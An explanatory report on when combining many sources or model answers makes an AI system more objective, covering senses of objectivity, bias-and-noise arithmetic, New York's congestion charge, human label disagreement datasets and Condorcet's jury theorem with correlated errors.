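# When does aggregating many viewpoints make an AI system more objective?

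## What aggregation and objectivity mean

Aggregation means combining several inputs into one output by voting, averaging, weighting or summarising. Electoral commissions aggregate votes, and medical researchers aggregate trials. AI systems now aggregate all the time, mostly using language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Suppose someone asks such a system whether a city's new congestion charge has reduced traffic. The system reads forty documents, including a council evaluation, two academic studies, some news reports and about thirty opinion columns, and returns a single paragraph headed "a balanced answer".

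For that paragraph to be more objective than one of the documents, the documents would have to err in different directions, so that their errors offset one another. The system would also have to treat documents the same way whichever side they favoured, and change its answer if one document exposed a mistake in the others. The choice of comparison matters too, because a blend of forty documents may easily be more objective than a column picked at random but less objective than the council evaluation alone.

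In this report, a source is anything that contributes a judgment to the aggregate: a person, a document, a model, or one sampled answer from a model. The pool is the full set of sources.

### Where AI systems aggregate

AI systems aggregate viewpoints in five places, and one answer can pass through several of them. The first is training, where a model learns from the writing of an enormous number of people. According to *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), the model's outputs reflect the distribution of views in that writing. The paper adds that models mostly reflect past views and may be slow to follow a shift of opinion among, say, physicists. How much each view counts depends on how often people wrote it down and which texts the developer kept.

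Aggregation also happens after training. Developers ask one model the same question repeatedly, say, twenty times, and keep the most frequent answer. They also combine answers from several models, sometimes to grade another model's work. Retrieval systems fetch many documents and compose an answer from them, as in the congestion-charge case. Some systems summarise many people's opinions, for instance by condensing thousands of comments on a planning proposal into one page.

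### Three senses of objectivity

Philosophers of science have never agreed on one meaning of "objective". *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (Douglas, 2004) distinguishes eight senses and argues that none reduces to the others. For aggregation, it is enough to distinguish factual accuracy, impartial procedures, and the ability to withstand criticism from different standpoints.

Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger's *Scientific Objectivity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with objectivity as accuracy, meaning that a claim is objective if it correctly describes some aspect of the world. A tree looks taller as one walks towards it, but its height, the objective part, stays the same. Koskinen reports in *Values and Objectivity* that philosophers have almost unanimously rejected the ambitious version of this idea, a description of the world from no perspective at all. Evidence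 alone is rarely enough to single out one theory, and observers interpret evidence through theories they already hold. This report needs only a modest version, in which there is a fact about whether the counters at the city boundary recorded fewer cars after the charge. Douglas's "convergent" sense gives a practical test for accuracy. Confidence in a result should grow when separate methods arrive at it, as when a birdwatcher identifies a species by colour and then by song. The test is weaker when the methods are less independent, so forty documents that all repeat one press release count as only one method.

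Impartiality of procedure means that the same inputs give the same result no matter who carries out the procedure. Douglas's example is marking a multiple-choice test, which needs no judgment once the key exists. This kind of objectivity removes the whims of the person in charge, but not the values in the rule itself. Reiss and Sprenger describe how the Nixon administration tied social security payments to the consumer-price index so that increases would be automatic instead of politically negotiated. Yet the index rests on the contested ethical claim that whatever a consumer prefers is better for that consumer.

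A rule that gives each of the forty documents one vote is impartial in the same way, because anyone can run it and get the same result. But it lets thirty columnists outvote two studies, and someone chose to count documents rather than studies or authors. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that every data-based system is a reduction of the world that particular people chose for particular purposes. Choices left unstated are hidden assumptions, not objective ones, and many of them probably favour whoever designed the system.

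The idea of objectivity as survival of criticism comes largely from the philosopher Helen Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, and earlier books. Longino starts from the gap between data and hypotheses. If exposure to a hormone goes together with a certain behaviour, that is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only for someone who already assumes that hormones regulate such processes and are not mere by-products of them. Researchers seldom state assumptions like this, and social values can enter through them. Since no one can be relied on to notice their own, Longino looks to the community and asks whether criticism from varied perspectives can reach the assumptions and change them. The community needs

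- recognised venues for criticism;
- uptake, meaning that beliefs change in response;
- public standards to which critics can appeal;
- "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, under which expertise may count but rank and money may not.

A tally of documents does not meet Longino's condition of uptake, because it does not change in response to criticism. Suppose thirty of the forty documents report a fall in traffic, and one of the other ten points out that all thirty compare a school-term month before the charge with a holiday month after it. The tally is still thirty to ten, but the objection, if correct, would invalidate all thirty comparisons. Under Longino's conditions, an answer could not count as objective until it had addressed that objection.

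Criticism also needs somebody to respond to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* recounts an argument by Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla about research teams whose members cannot assess one another's methods. They argue that a "wisdom of crowds" model, in which local differences in standards cancel out, may be adequate for reliable results but not for accountability, because it does not settle who can speak for the integrity of the work. An AI summary can have the same defect if it gives a correct figure that nobody is in a position to defend.

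Freedman (2009) objects that Longino's account of objectivity comes down to agreement about local standards, and that its reason for wanting diverse investigators is political. The objection is serious wherever a fact could settle the matter, since a community might meet all four of Longino's conditions and still agree on something false. Longino concedes that assumptions shared by every member escape criticism, and that the process may even strengthen them. Longino's remedy is criticism from outside the community, which is not always available. It therefore seems reasonable to check an answer against the facts where that is possible, and to give criticism most weight where it isn't possible or where everyone who gathered the facts may have made the same assumption.

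### Seeming neutral

A text can have none of these qualities and still look neutral. Readers may trust it because it gives each side a paragraph, avoids strong adjectives and settles near the middle. A position gains no support from the evidence just by lying between two others, as Max Weber argued in 1917 and Reiss and Sprenger repeat. If one study finds that the charge cut traffic by 2% and another finds 20%, 11% is not more likely just because it is halfway between them. Averages are often more accurate than the individual estimates because errors in opposite directions cancel, but the errors may not run in opposite directions.

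Douglas defends taking a middle position when a conflict of values is legitimate and unresolved, such as the conflict between protecting industrial jobs and preventing the harm those industries do to health. A writer who considers the whole range of values in such a conflict and takes a balanced position has achieved something. Douglas would not extend this to a dispute with racist values at one end. Balancing values also doesn't help anyone answer factual questions, such as how many cars crossed the boundary.

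Douglas observes that all uses of "objective" share the rhetorical force of "I endorse this and you should too". Koskinen tries to specify what that endorsement means. On this account, calling something objective means that people can safely rely on it because someone has effectively reduced an important risk of error arising from human imperfection. A developer who calls a summary objective should therefore be able to name the risk and the step that reduced it.

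Language models have given this old argument a new form. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a model trained on laws, religious teachings, fiction, journalism and ordinary conversation might offer a "view from everywhere", and so approximate a moral standpoint that no single person can occupy. Neuman presents this as a research programme and acknowledges that the model may instead simply average its corpus, reproduce the outlook of the institutions that write the most, and repeat the universalistic language that its later training rewarded. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, reply that a model always has a particular standpoint, which builds up in layers from the corpus through tuning, the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) and the application to the live conversation. Both arguments are conceptual,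 and no measurement decides between them. The layered account fits better with how developers build these systems, since people select the texts and write the instructions.

### Bias and noise

Accuracy, unlike the other senses, has a simple formula. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein introduce its two parts, bias and noise, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with the example of a shooting arcade, where teams of five friends share a rifle and each person fires once. One team's shots show bias because they all land in the same area away from the bull's-eye, and a sixth shot would probably land there too. Noise is scatter, the error that differs from shot to shot.

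Let the true fall in traffic be *t*. Each of *n* sources reports *t* + *b* + *e*, where *b* is a bias common to all of them and *e* is the source's own noise. The noise is zero on average, has variance *s*², and is independent from source to source. The average of the reports then misses the truth by *b* plus the average of the *n* noise terms. Squaring this miss gives *b*², a cross term, and the square of the averaged noise. In expectation the cross term vanishes, because the noise is zero on average, and the last term equals *s*²/*n*. Hence:

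expected squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*n*

With *b* = 2 and *s* = 6, the numbers come out as follows.

| Sources averaged | Bias part, *b*² | Noise part, *s*²/*n* | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.36 | 4.36 |

Averaging nine sources cuts the error to 8, a fifth of the error with one source, but adding another ninety-one lowers it by only 3.64. No number of sources brings the error below 4. If the noise is correlated across sources, its contribution stops falling before it reaches zero, so the minimum error is higher. A single source with no bias and a noise of 1.5 has an expected squared error of 2.25, which is lower than the error from averaging a million sources of the kind in the table. Halving the bias of the nine sources would lower their error from 8 to 5, nearly as much as adding the other ninety-one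 would.

Averaging also makes a biased answer look more certain. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and an analyst draws the usual 95% interval around the average, using only the noise to set its width. With one source, the interval is wide and contains the true value about 94% of the time. With nine sources, it contains the true value 83% of the time. With a hundred, the interval extends only 1.2 on either side of an average that is typically off by 2, and it contains the true value about 8% of the time. Someone who judged the averages by how closely they repeat would trust the hundred-source average most.

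Election polls give a realistic idea of how large bias can be, because the election later supplies the true value. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman studied 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races in the United States between 1998 and 2014. As *Survey Statistics* (2026) explains, they defined the bias in a race as the average of its polls minus the result. One poll of 609 people in Tennessee in 2012 put Republican support at 63.4%, and the result was 60.4%. Separating that 3-point miss into bias and noise requires several polls of the same race. In presidential elections from 2000 to 2012, the bias averaged 1 point, ignoring its direction. A sample of about 600 has a sampling noise of roughly 2 points, so if sampling were the only noise, averaging four polls would reduce the noise to the size of the bias.

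What counts as bias depends on whose judgments are pooled. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models each evaluator's persistent bias as a part shared by all evaluators plus a part that varies among them, and adds "occasion noise", which varies from one judgment to the next. Sampling one model repeatedly averages away only the occasion noise. Suppose the variance of 36 consists of 20 from the unrelated leanings of individual models and 16 from occasion noise. The average of a hundred answers from one randomly chosen model then has an expected squared error of 4 + 20 + 0.16 = 24.16, where 4 is the squared shared bias. Averaging one answer from each of a hundred models reduces this to 4 + 0.36 = 4.36.

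None of this applies to systems that keep only the highest-scoring of many sampled answers. Noise in the scores does not cancel in these systems, because an answer is more likely to win if its score is too high by chance. For equally good candidates, Arbuzov gives the average excess in the winning score as the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the winning score is on average about 9 points too high with ten candidates and about 15 points too high with a hundred.

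All these calculations need a true value, *t*, because the bias *b* is a distance from it. Murray-Rust and colleagues make a similar complaint about everyday talk of biased language models, since bias is relative to a standard and everyday use of the word doesn't supply one. Traffic counters provide a standard for judging whether the charge reduced traffic. Forty documents on whether the charge is fair to people who have to drive to work would still yield an average opinion, but with no such standard, the formula could not give its error.

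## Decide whether the question has an answer to be found

Anyone who builds an aggregator first has to decide whether the question has an independent standard, meaning a fact that makes an answer right or wrong whatever procedure produced it. The number of beans in a jar is such a fact, because it stays the same however people estimate it. A raffle has no such standard, because the draw itself makes somebody the winner. The philosopher David Estlund points out in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* that the standard only has to be independent of the procedure people actually used, so what citizens would agree on after an ideal discussion could be a standard for a real vote.

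Without a standard, "reducing error" has no clear meaning, which is why the formula for bias and noise could not give an error for opinions on the charge's fairness. An average of residents' ratings measures how fair they think the charge is, which is a fact about residents, but it doesn't establish whether the charge is fair. An aggregator can look accurate because it has answered the first question instead of the second.

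### Sorting the parts of a question

"Should a city charge drivers to enter its centre?" has parts of several kinds. Three tests, taken in order, will separate most of them.

1. Name an observation that would count against an answer. If people could make it now, this part is a question of evidence. If they have to wait for it, it is a forecast.
2. If two people accept the same observations and still disagree, replace the disputed word with what each of them means by it. If the disagreement disappears, it was about a definition.
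3. If they still disagree, the question is one of value.

| Part of the question | What could show an answer to be wrong | What the aggregator should return |
|---|---|---|
| Did such charges cut traffic elsewhere? | Measured traffic, set against an estimate of traffic without the charge | An estimate with a margin of error |
| Will this charge cut traffic? | The same comparison on a stated later date | A probability |
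| What counts as congestion? | Nothing, though a definition may suit a purpose badly | The result under each definition |
| Is the charge fair to poorer drivers? | No measurement alone | The main positions with their reasons and supporters, or a decision together with the rule that produced it |

New York's congestion charge provides examples for all four rows. Since January 2025, most cars entering Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours have paid $9. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) compared Google Maps speeds in the zone with speeds predicted from other large American cities. They estimated that the charge raised speeds by 11% overall, with a gain of 15% in the first four months and 10% after that. They detected no effect on fine particles in the air, spending in shops and restaurants, or the number of people on foot. This part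 of the question has an independent standard, but nobody can observe it directly because we can't see what would have happened in Manhattan without the charge. The estimate therefore depends on how good the comparison with other cities is.

For the forecast, Cook and colleagues cite a survey taken before the launch, in which 90% of economists agreed that the charge would substantially reduce congestion in the zone. Most were unsure whether traffic would increase just outside it. Speeds rose in both places. The economists did well, but the 90% is the share who agreed, not a probability, and no one had defined a "substantial" reduction. Anyone could have scored a forecast such as "Speeds will be at least 5% above the comparison after one year." The programme's environmental assessments had projected more air pollution along highways outside the zone. *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much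 about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026) reports that the city's health department found no such increase in the first year.

The definition matters. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) compares several measures of traffic. Fewer vehicles were entering the zone than in the charge's first year. The city's indicator of yellow-taxi speeds had fallen, the state's before-and-after speeds had risen, and the Google Maps study estimated that speeds were higher than they would have been without the charge. All of these can be true, because traffic can be slower than it was last year and still faster than it would have been without the charge. The measures answer different questions, so averaging them would not produce a meaningful number.

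Commentators can likewise reach opposite verdicts without disputing the facts. Kessler (2026), in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*, calls the benefits of congestion pricing "unequivocal" and cites faster journeys and fewer collisions. Curtis (2026), in *One Year Later, Turns Out Congestion Pricing Has Been a Failure*, judges it by air quality, which had hardly changed. Charles Komanoff, in an article listed on Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing* page, answers that the charge was never about air quality. An aggregator that counted one vote for success and one for failure would report mixed results. It would be more informative to report that traffic is faster and the air is about the same, which leaves open what the charge ought to achieve.

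Even the question of fairness has a factual part. A driver who pays $9 on 250 working days spends $2,250 a year before any discount, which is 7.5% of a $30,000 income and 1.5% of a $150,000 one. Cook and colleagues also found that richer and poorer neighbourhoods shared in the speed gains. People who accept all of this can still disagree about the charge, because those who think it should take the same share of everyone's income will object, while others may accept it because they give more weight to bus and subway passengers, whose service the revenue supports.

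### When disagreement is information

The three tests are easy to apply when people explain their answers, but often an aggregator has only the conflicting answers. Researchers who study human labelling have worked on this problem for years. Developers pay people to label examples for training and testing models, and have usually treated the majority label as correct. In one common task, natural language inference, the labeller reads a context and a statement and decides whether the context makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

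Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. Two thirds of the items came from two standard test sets, and they chose only those on which just three of the original five labellers had agreed. The rest came from a related task, in which labellers pick the more likely of two explanations for how a story developed. To keep out careless workers, they required everyone to pass a test of easy items and mixed more easy items into the real work.

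The new majority differed from the old label on 25% and 32% of the items from the two standard sets, and on 11% of the others. The differing items from the standard sets make up only about 4% and 5% of the full sets, which also contain many uncontested items.

The extra labels settled one item and showed that another was a real split. Both items began with three votes for "definitely correct" and two for "neither". In the first, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Of the 100 new labellers, 93 chose "neither". In the second, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The new labellers split 50 to 50. This estimate is more precise than one from five labels, because the standard error of a share near one half is about 22 percentage points with five labels and 5 with 100.

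Nie and colleagues then had a separate group of 100 people label a sample of 200 items from each set. On a scale from 0 (identical spreads of labels) to 1 (completely different spreads), the two groups differed by 0.04 to 0.07 on average, while the best models of the time differed from the human spread by more than 0.2. The disagreement is therefore a stable feature of the population. But this doesn't make both answers valid, because if half the population misreads an item in the same way, another hundred people will reproduce the misreading.

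In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from valid differences. They had four annotators relabel 500 ChaosNLI items and explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation. One item gave 5 or 6 cents as a possible low price for newspaper inserts, and annotators had to judge whether inserts could cost as much as $5. The annotator who had called this a contradiction later rejected their own explanation, although two other annotators found it sensible, so the label counted as an error. Such errors turned up in 37.6% of the items. After removing them, the researchers still had an average of 1.5 different labels per item, down from about 1.76.

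*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to test whether labellers behave as if they were all aiming at one truth. If they do, whether they accept a label should vary mostly because some items are hard for everybody. If each labeller has a truth of their own, it should vary mostly because of stable differences between people, including which pairs regularly accept each other's reasoning. The paper concludes that the data lean towards individual truths but do not prove them, since two people may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training.

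The lean looks slight. On the model's scale, variation between items was 0.94, compared with 0.23 for particular pairs and 0.02 for the people who wrote the labels. The largest component, 1.16, was variation in how readily each judge accepted labels, but with only four judges, this may mostly reflect one or two strict people.

The dispute over majority labels therefore remains unresolved. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) argues that in subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, majority labels can build in the majority's perspective, because a phrase may be acceptable in one group and offensive in another. Nie and colleagues would score models against the whole spread of human answers. But a model that matched the original spread perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes, which made up about 15% of the distinct labels in VariErr. The case for the majority label is strongest where the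 instructions settle the answer. Headphones do not make it *definitely* correct that someone is listening to music, so the 93 were right, but because of what the words mean rather than how many people agreed. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) takes the most defensible position, which is not to classify disagreement as signal or noise in advance.

Sometimes the pattern of disagreement suggests its cause. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people sorted camera frames by how much the cloud hid. When the reference label was "cloudy", 59% of votes went to the neighbouring category "obscured" and only 21% to "cloudy". The same confusion appeared in every session, despite written rules. The most likely cause is the border between the two categories, and the sensible remedies are to redraw the border or merge the categories.

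Having a model reason at length does not solve the problem of ambiguous items. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) gave seven models one another's written reasoning on ChaosNLI items. On one of the standard sets, the reasoning text accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy, which depends only on the top answer. It accounted for 9% of the variation in how closely the models matched the spread of human answers, while the choice of model accounted for 83%. An aggregator that needs to know how opinion divides should ask people and keep their reasons along with their answers.

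### Can votes track moral truth?

People may disagree about the parachute only because they mean different things by "falling", but when they disagree about whether a road charge is fair, they may also disagree about whether there is any fact to find.

Moral realists think moral questions have answers to be found, because some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that nearly everyone accepts moral truth in at least a minimal sense, because anyone who thinks gender discrimination is unjust accepts that the claim "gender discrimination is unjust" is true. If some answers are better than others, a procedure's tendency to find the better ones counts in its favour. Realists can then appeal to the jury theorem, under which the majority of a large group of independent and fairly reliable voters is almost always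 right. The theorem applies only to decisions with an independent standard of correctness, which *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls "correctness-apt". *Voting in Search of the Public Good* defends appealing to the theorem because voters are at least sometimes trying to identify the policy that best serves the public.

Realists have to explain how anyone could know that the voters are reliable. A city can check people's past answers about traffic against later measurements, but no measurement reveals who was right about fairness. If a common prejudice makes voters worse than chance, a larger electorate is more likely to get the answer wrong. Estlund argues that a voter in the minority has no firmer basis for trusting the majority's reliability than for trusting their own moral judgment. Democracies also reach opposite decisions on assisted dying and drug laws, which is hard to explain if legislatures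 reliably track one moral truth. A realist can reply that circumstances differ between countries, but would have to show that the differences matter morally. Public agreement may also be weak evidence because, according to studies cited in Hill and Garner's *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, people conform strongly when they display their moral views to others.

Estlund goes further by imagining a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on which you have no firm view. You know that 999 of the statements are true, and you draw a card that says physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks you could consistently grant that the card is almost certainly correct and still not accept the judgment as your own. This argument is less convincing than the point about reliability. Someone who believed the odds would seem to have an excellent reason to accept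 the statement, though they would not understand why it is true.

Proceduralists say that the fairness of the procedure is the only standard for judging a collective decision. Their best argument is that conscientious people disagree about justice, and none of them has to defer to another's moral expertise. A vote in which everyone counts equally gives the losers a reason to accept the result without admitting they were wrong. *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015) sketches a "deflationary model" of democracy that also has no independent standard of correctness.

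But tossing a coin is fair too. Estlund observes that hardly anyone would accept laws chosen that way, so people must want something from voting besides fairness. A proceduralist may answer that a vote, unlike a coin toss, tends to select what most people think best. That is a real difference, but fairness alone does not explain why an option with more supporters should have a better chance of winning, so the proceduralist needs a further argument.

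Estlund's own view, epistemic proceduralism, combines the two. A democratic decision is binding because it comes from a procedure that people with any reasonable point of view can accept as fair and as better than chance at finding good answers. It remains binding even when the answer is wrong. Estlund's model is a jury trial. A jailer may not free a convicted prisoner because he privately believes the prisoner is innocent, but he would have little reason to respect verdicts drawn at random. This explains why people obey laws they consider mistaken, and why flipping a coin would not be an acceptable way to decide. It also does not entitle experts to rule, since knowing the right answer does not give anybody the right to impose it.

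Estlund still has to explain why voting beats chance on questions where people disagree about what counts as success. He rejects the jury theorem as an explanation and relies on open discussion among sincere participants who weigh arguments without regard to who makes them. Real debates may fall well short of that. Estlund also admits that he has no decisive argument against letting one randomly chosen citizen make each decision. Critics can also ask who decides which points of view are reasonable.

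*The epistemic circumstances of democracy* asks the more practical question of whether anyone has independent authority on what the correct decision is. A vote is probably the wrong method if someone does, but there is an initial case for deciding democratically if no one does. For the road charge, this would leave the effect on speeds to people who can measure it and the fairness of the burden to the city's voters. A referendum could then bind the losing side without implying that they were wrong about fairness. A language model that tallies the same opinions has no authority to bind anyone, so it should present the result only as a count of opinions.

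## Check that the sources are more often right than wrong

Some questions, such as whether a road charge raised traffic speeds, have an independent standard, and a vote among sources can help answer them. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when such a vote helps, and his jury theorem is the best-known argument for trusting a majority. By the same arithmetic, if the sources are more often wrong than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single source, so anyone who relies on a majority needs to know how often the sources are right.

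### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose an odd number of sources, *n*, answer a yes-or-no question, and the aggregator returns the majority's answer. Condorcet made two assumptions:

- competence: every source has the same probability, *p*, of answering correctly, and *p* is above one half;
- independence: given the truth, one source's error tells nothing about another's.

The majority is then more likely to be right than any single source, and its accuracy rises towards 1 as the pool grows. To calculate it, add up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of the sources are right:

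majority accuracy = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the *n* sources are right. If three sources each have a competence of 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) calculated the figures for larger groups with competences of 0.51 and 0.6. The figures for 0.4 follow by symmetry.

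| Sources | Competence 0.4 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 1,001 | under 0.001 | 0.74 | over 0.999 |

The theorem holds because votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. With 11 sources that are each right with probability 0.6, the expected number of correct votes is 6.6 and a typical deviation is 1.6, so a wrong majority (five correct votes or fewer) is only about one deviation away. With 101 sources, the expected number is 60.6 and the typical deviation is 4.9, so a wrong majority is about two deviations away. Wrong majorities become less likely as the number of sources *n* grows because the expected lead of correct votes over wrong ones grows in proportion to *n*, while the typical deviation grows only with the square root of *n*.

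*Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) outlines the usual proof that accuracy keeps rising as sources are added two at a time. Two new votes can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote. They then correct a wrong result if both are right, and overturn a correct result if both are wrong. These two outcomes occur in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that each source is right. If *p* is 0.6, the ratio is 3 to 2.

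Majority voting amplifies the sources' tendency to be right or wrong. If each source has a 0.4 chance of being right, adding two more is more likely to make a correct majority wrong than to make a wrong one correct, by a ratio of 3 to 2. Eleven such sources produce a correct majority only a quarter of the time, and 101 of them almost never do.

The theorem also assumes that people vote for the answer they believe, and *Jury Theorems* describes how even well-meaning voters might not. For example, one of nine jurors might think the defendant guilty but reason that a single vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues think the defendant innocent, which makes guilt less likely than it seemed, so the juror votes to acquit. If everyone reasons like this, the jury acquits a defendant whom all nine believe guilty. This reasoning no longer persuades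 jurors who care even slightly about voting honestly, at least in a large group, where one vote rarely decides the outcome.

### Unequal sources and several answers

Most pools mix strong and weak sources, and a majority vote can be less accurate than the best source alone. Suppose one analyst is right with probability 0.9 and two others with probability 0.6. The majority is right if the strong analyst is right and at least one other agrees (0.9 × 0.84), or if the strong analyst is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36). These add up to 0.79, which is 11 points below the strong analyst alone. Weak sources can together be more accurate than one strong source, but only if there are many of them. By List and Goodin's figures, a majority of 51 independent sources at 0.6 is right with probability 0.93.

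A pool of unequally competent sources still approaches certainty as it grows if average competence stays above one half. But its accuracy may not rise with every addition. *Jury Theorems* explains that if each new member is weaker than the last and competence falls towards one half fast enough, the majority's accuracy can sink towards that of a coin toss. A retrieval system that reads down a list of documents ranked by quality adds sources in this order, so it can lose accuracy by reading further. This danger disappears if the members are drawn at random from a set of competent sources. Kaniovski reports a proof by Berend and Sapir that adding a random member to a randomly chosen group always helps.

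An aggregator that knows each source's competence can give the stronger sources more weight. A source with a competence of 0.9 is right nine times for each error, while one at 0.6 is right 1.5 times for each error. If the sources are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, these odds multiply. Five sources at 0.6 that agree have combined odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the aggregator should still favor a single 0.9 source that disagrees with them. Six have combined odds of about 11.4 to 1 and should outweigh it. A source at 0.5 should get no weight, and a source below 0.5 should get negative weight, since its answer is evidence for the opposite one.

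When a question has more than two possible answers, an aggregator usually returns the most common answer, whether or not it has a majority. List and Goodin proved that a large enough pool will almost certainly choose correctly if each source is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Each source's chance of being right can then be well below one half.

How fast accuracy rises with the number of sources depends on how the errors are distributed among the wrong answers. In one of their examples, each source picks the right answer with probability 0.4 and the two wrong answers with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. With 101 sources, the right answer gets more votes than any other 69% of the time. In another example, each source picks the right answer with probability only 0.35, but there are four wrong answers, and the most popular of them has probability 0.2. The right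 answer then wins 97% of the time with 101 sources. The second pool is more accurate even though its individual sources are less accurate, because their errors are more spread out. But if one wrong answer is more popular than the right one, a larger pool is more likely to choose it. If a model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, sampling it a thousand times instead of twenty will not correct the error.

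### Misleading questions

Taken literally, the theorem implies that a town of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would choose wrongly less than once in seven billion decisions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) take this implausible result as a sign that one of the theorem's assumptions is false, and they think it is independence.

In their example, a government asks economists late in 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists never communicate, so they can't copy each other. But they all read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and most rely on the same theory about how prices move together. If one of them is wrong, the shared evidence is probably misleading, so the others are probably wrong too. A shared cause unrelated to the evidence, such as hot weather that gives everyone a headache, would also link their errors.

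Independence becomes plausible once we hold fixed the particular question and everything the sources share. The remaining influences are private, such as whether one economist slept badly or misread a table, and there is no reason for them to coincide. However, holding the question fixed undermines the other assumption, that each source is more likely to be right than wrong. In their handbook chapter, also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera's recording. Jurors may have a better than even chance of being right on average across trials, but in this trial their chance is far below one half, because they are likely to be right only if they ignore the recording.

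The thirty documents that compared a school-term month before the congestion charge with a holiday month after it posed the same problem. People working separately and carefully could still have reached the same wrong conclusion from that comparison.

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore let competence vary from question to question. As the pool grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right on questions where competence is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong on misleading questions, where it is below one half. The pool's accuracy thus approaches the share of questions on which competence is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half.

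Suppose each source has an 80% chance of being right on 70% of questions and a 30% chance on the other 30%. Each source is then right 65% of the time overall (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65). The last column shows the majority accuracy you would expect if you knew only this average and applied Condorcet's formula.

| Sources | Majority accuracy on ordinary questions | On misleading questions | On all questions | Condorcet's formula with *p* = 0.65 |
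|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 101 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.999 |

The average doesn't show that the sources are dependent. If one source turns out to be wrong, the probability that the question is misleading rises from 30% to 60%, and the probability that the next source is right drops from 65% to 50%.

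Accuracy in this example peaks at nine sources and then declines slightly. By that point the majority is nearly always right on ordinary questions, so adding sources helps little there, but it makes the majority even less likely to be right on misleading questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a more extreme case in which each source has a 99% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 49% chance on the other half. A single source is right 74% of the time overall, but a majority of 1,001 sources is right only about 63% of the time, and that figure falls toward 50% as more sources are added.

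They prove that larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones if a competence of 0.7 is at least as common as 0.3, 0.6 at least as common as 0.4, and so on for every such pair. An average competence above one half is not enough to guarantee this. The example in the table violates the condition because 0.3 occurs and 0.7 never does. If the ordinary questions had a competence of 0.7 instead, an individual would be right 58% of the time and the majority's accuracy would climb steadily to 70% as the group grew.

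Better evidence can raise the 70% ceiling, though adding more sources cannot. If the author who noticed the school holidays tells the other thirty, a misleading question may become an ordinary one. Discussion looks harmful in Condorcet's version because it makes votes dependent, but the revised version treats whatever people share as part of the question, so discussion helps if it makes the question easier. If discussion turned a third of the example's misleading questions into ordinary ones, the ceiling would rise from 70% to 80%. *Jury Theorems*, the encyclopedia entry, adds that discussion sometimes does harm, when people share misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

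The entry also says that a pool comes closest to Condorcet's promise when each source produces new evidence of its own. Chemists who each run a separate test for a molecule do this, as do extra traffic counters on different roads. Even then, an unusually acidic liquid could spoil every chemist's test at once.

### Can anyone know the competence in advance?

Dietrich (2008) raises a difficult objection in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*. Evidence is misleading if it points away from the truth, so one can't know whether a question is misleading without already knowing its answer. An observer can often see that the evidence strongly suggests "yes". Most sources will then say "yes", so their competence is close to 1 if that answer is right and close to 0 if it is wrong. Deciding which is the case may be harder than answering the original question.

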